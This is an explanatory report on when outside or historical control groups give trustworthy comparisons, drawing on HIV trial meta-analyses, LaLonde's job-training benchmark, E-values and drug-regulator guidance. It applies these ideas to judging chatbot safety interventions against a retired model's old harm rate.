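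Anchoring can fail badly, as a comparison of HIV treatments shows. Chou and colleagues compared two kinds of combination therapy, one based on drugs called NNRTIs and the other on protease inhibitors. In 12 trials that compared them directly, the odds of suppressing the virus were 1.60 times as high with NNRTIs. An indirect comparison, using 14 trials of one or the other against an older two-drug treatment, gave an odds ratio of 0.26, which favoured protease inhibitors. Both results were statistically significant.

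Signorovitch, Ayyagari and colleagues, in *Causal inference and adjustment for reference-arm risk in indirect treatment comparison meta-analysis*, reanalysed these trials after excluding three trials of an NNRTI that doctors no longer recommend. Adjusting for patients' sex and immune cell counts didn't resolve the contradiction. Even after this adjustment, patients in the reference arms, who took the older treatment, had 3.9 times the odds of success in the NNRTI trials as in the protease inhibitor trials. HIV care was changing quickly, and the two groups of trials probably took place at different stages of that change.

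Ordinary anchoring assumes that a drug multiplies the odds of success by the same factor however well the reference patients do. Signorovitch and colleagues replaced this assumption with an equation:

Y = α + βX + θZ

Y is the log odds of success on the new drug, X is the log odds on the reference treatment in the same trial, and Z records which new drug the trial tested. Ordinary anchoring fixes β, the coefficient on X, at 1, but the researchers estimated it from the trials. When they did this and adjusted for sex and cell counts, the indirect result switched direction and came close to the direct result.

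The researchers already knew the direct result, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The method also needs several trials of each drug, because β can't be separated from θ with only one trial of each. An evaluator with one old study and one new one can see from the reference arms that something differed, but has to assume how that difference changes the effects.

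### A test with a known answer

The best-known test of these adjustments began with a randomised trial of job training in the United States. The National Supported Work programme gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training. The men in the programme were mostly former drug addicts, ex-offenders and school dropouts. In the economist Robert LaLonde's sample of 722 men, those assigned to training earned $886 more in 1978 than the control group.

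In 1986 LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with men from two national surveys to test whether the standard statistical methods could recover the trial's estimate of $886. The men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trial's participants. The table gives some of LaLonde's estimates, as reproduced by Imbens and Xu.

| Method | Trial's own control group | Current Population Survey | Panel Study of Income Dynamics |
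|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +$886 | −$8,870 | −$15,578 |
| Adjusted for age, education and race | +$798 | −$4,416 | −$8,067 |
| Growth in earnings since 1975 | +$847 | +$1,714 | +$425 |
| Adjusted for all recorded characteristics | +$662 | −$805 | −$1,228 |

With the second survey, the population gap was about −$16,500, large enough to make a helpful programme look very harmful. Adjusting for all the recorded variables removed nearly 90% of that gap, but the remainder was still larger than the programme's effect, so the estimate had the wrong sign. Comparing earnings growth came closer, but also adjusting for age changed the estimate from +$425 to −$749. LaLonde concluded that such evaluations could contain large and unknown biases.

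In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 185 of the 297 in the training group, and used propensity scores to discard survey members unlike them. Their estimates were close to the $1,794 effect that the randomised trial gave for this sample.

The success depended on the sample. Imbens and Xu applied modern methods, including machine learning, to LaLonde's original male sample, which lacks 1974 earnings. After they trimmed the sample for overlap, the methods mostly agreed, but most of the estimates were negative. Smith and Todd reported similar failures in 2001 and 2005.

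Even in Dehejia and Wahba's sample, the results varied with the survey. With the Current Population Survey, every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near the randomised result of $1,794. With the other survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After trimming, the comparison with that second survey gave only negative estimates, while the randomised result for the men who remained was +$306. The standard errors were large enough for chance to explain that disagreement. Trimming also changes which men the estimate describes, and here the randomised result fell from $1,794 to $306.

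Imbens and Xu then ran a *placebo test*, using earnings in 1975 as the outcome. Training hadn't started, so the true effect was zero. The trial's own control group gave an estimate near zero, but both surveys gave large negative estimates with every method, before and after trimming. The men in the programme were already earning less than survey members with the same recorded characteristics. This gap may mean only that it is essential to adjust for 1975 earnings, which the test can't do because they are its outcome, but it may also reflect an unrecorded difference such as perseverance. A researcher without the randomised result would have had good reason to distrust the estimates near $1,794.

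Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a study of how lottery prizes affected later earnings in Massachusetts, and placebo tests supported the adjusted comparison. The data included six years of earnings from before each win. A long record of earlier outcomes probably captures many differences that age and education miss.

An evaluator who can no longer run the control can do a similar test with any model that is still available. The evaluator runs that model on both sets of prompts, reweights its results on the control's prompts to the arms' mix, and compares the reweighted score with the model's actual score on the arms' prompts. If the reweighted score is 13% and the actual score is 8%, the adjustment has missed some difference between the two sets, and it may well miss the same difference for the control. A match is less conclusive, because the retired control may have had weaknesses that the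 available model doesn't share.

### How large a gap would erase the result?

After adjusting, the evaluator can calculate how wrong the adjustment would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The helpful intervention scores 9% against an adjusted control of 12%, so a remaining population gap of 3 points would erase its effect. The control would score 9% if it failed on only 25% of the arms' hard prompts instead of 40%, since 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. It would also score 9% if about 43% of the prompts labelled hard were really easy, which the evaluator could check by reading a sample of those prompts.

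The same calculation works for unadjusted results. Any arm whose lead over the control is smaller than the gap between the populations loses that lead, so the same number can be compared with every lead in the table. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, changing the prompt set typically moved a model's harm rate by about 10 points, so a 5-point lead over a copied control is weak evidence for any arm.

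When the control's set lacks some kinds of prompt, the evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest overall failure rates the control could have had. Suppose the control's adjusted failure rate is 12% on text-only prompts, which make up 90% of the arms' set, and its failure rate on the other 10%, which contain images, is unknown. It might have failed on none of the image prompts or on all of them, so its overall failure rate is between 10.8% and 20.8%. An arm that fails on 9% of the full set beats the control in either case, apart from sampling error, but an arm that fails on 12% may be better or worse.

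Epidemiologists often summarise this kind of sensitivity with the *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It measures how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain a result away. Suppose a hidden feature is at most r times as common in one group as in the other and makes the outcome at most s times as likely. It can then create a false risk ratio of at most

rs / (r + s − 1)

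The E-value is the value that r and s must both reach for this limit to equal the observed ratio, R. Setting r = s = E and solving for E gives

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

If R is below 1, the evaluator uses 1/R instead. For the helpful intervention, R is 12/9, or 1.33, and the E-value is 2. A hidden feature could explain the result if it were twice as common among the control's reweighted prompts and doubled the chance of a harmful answer. If either ratio were below 2, the other would have to be above 2.

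That calculation ignores sampling error. With 1,000 prompts per condition, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect is a ratio of about 1.05, which has an E-value of only 1.3.

A large E-value is not reassuring by itself. The evaluator has to compare it with differences that plausibly exist between the prompt sets, and differences in difficulty can be very large. In the original table, the inert arm's 12% against the control's 26% is a ratio of 2.2, which has an E-value of 3.8. But hard prompts were 3 times as common in the control's set and 8 times as likely to get a harmful answer, so they could create a false ratio of up to 3 × 8 / (3 + 8 − 1) = 2.4, more than the ratio observed.

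### When regulators accept an outside control

In its guideline *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules between countries, restricts the use of outside controls to trials of treatments with a dramatic effect on a disease with a highly predictable course. Under the guideline, outcomes should also be objective, and the other factors that influence them should be well understood.

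The identity at the start of the report explains both conditions. If a disease takes nearly the same course in everyone, the control's result hardly varies between populations, so the population gap is small. A dramatic effect remains visible even with a moderate gap. Solid tumours, for example, rarely shrink without treatment. Cancer trials therefore often have no control group and count the patients whose tumours shrink, because the FDA accepts that the untreated rate would be close to zero in almost any group of patients. The ICH gives general anaesthesia as another example, since people don't spontaneously lose consciousness just as the anaesthetist gives the drug.

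A chatbot comparison could meet the same standard. If an unprotected model complied with 97% to 99% of the requests in every test set anyone had tried, and with a filter it complied with only 30% of a new set, a population gap would be unlikely to explain the drop. A chatbot whose harm rate is 5% on easy prompts and 40% on hard ones doesn't meet the standard, because its harm rate varies too much with the prompts.

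In its 2023 guidance, which was still listed as a draft in March 2026, the FDA warns that an outside control may be unsuitable for modest effects. It also advises against using one to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. An easier population could hide a real deterioration, and the same problem would affect a claim that a new model is "at least as safe" as its predecessor. The FDA adds that more complicated analyses usually require more assumptions, which often can't be substantiated.

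Weighting on patients' characteristics can't fix some faults in an outside control. The FDA describes a comparison that follows all patients from the day their previous treatment fails, but counts them in the drug group only if they receive the new drug. Patients who die before receiving it are therefore left out of that group, while the control group includes patients who die just as quickly, so the drug would appear to prolong life even if it did nothing.

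The UK medicines regulator's draft guideline (MHRA, 2025) leaves more room for outside controls. The regulator is more likely to accept one when a randomised trial would be unethical, impractical or very slow, or when the expected effect is large. But it prefers a small randomised control group supplemented with outside patients, partly because the two groups can be compared. If their results differ greatly, the supplement is hard to justify. European guidance is at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) recommends that the agency begin drafting some.

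The regulators also want the control chosen in advance, because a company that already knows its drug's results could search several databases for the patients who did worst. The MHRA suggests repeating the comparison with two or more outside controls, and the ICH suggests requiring the drug to do substantially better than the most favourable of them. An evaluator with three old scores for a retired model, say 26%, 19% and 14%, could likewise require an arm to score below 14%. This guards against picking a weak control, but all three old scores could still come from harder prompts than the arms received.

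### When no adjustment is credible

If the old report doesn't describe its prompts, the two sets share no kinds of case, or the adjustment fails its placebo test, the evaluator should leave the differences from the control out of the results table. A column headed "reduction" will mislead readers even if a footnote says that the populations differ.

The arms' results are still worth reporting, along with a description of the cases and the differences between the arms, which don't depend on the control. The text can include the control's old score with its date, source and known differences from the arms' runs. It also helps to state how much the difference in populations would have to affect the scores to erase each arm's lead, and what evidence would show whether the arms really beat the control, such as the old model's saved answers.

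For the chatbot, the report might read: "On our prompts, the three interventions gave harmful answers 9%, 12% and 15% of the time. The previous model's rate was 26% on a different set of prompts, which we could not obtain. We don't know whether any of the interventions is safer than the previous model. A 17-point difference in difficulty between the two sets would account for all three results."
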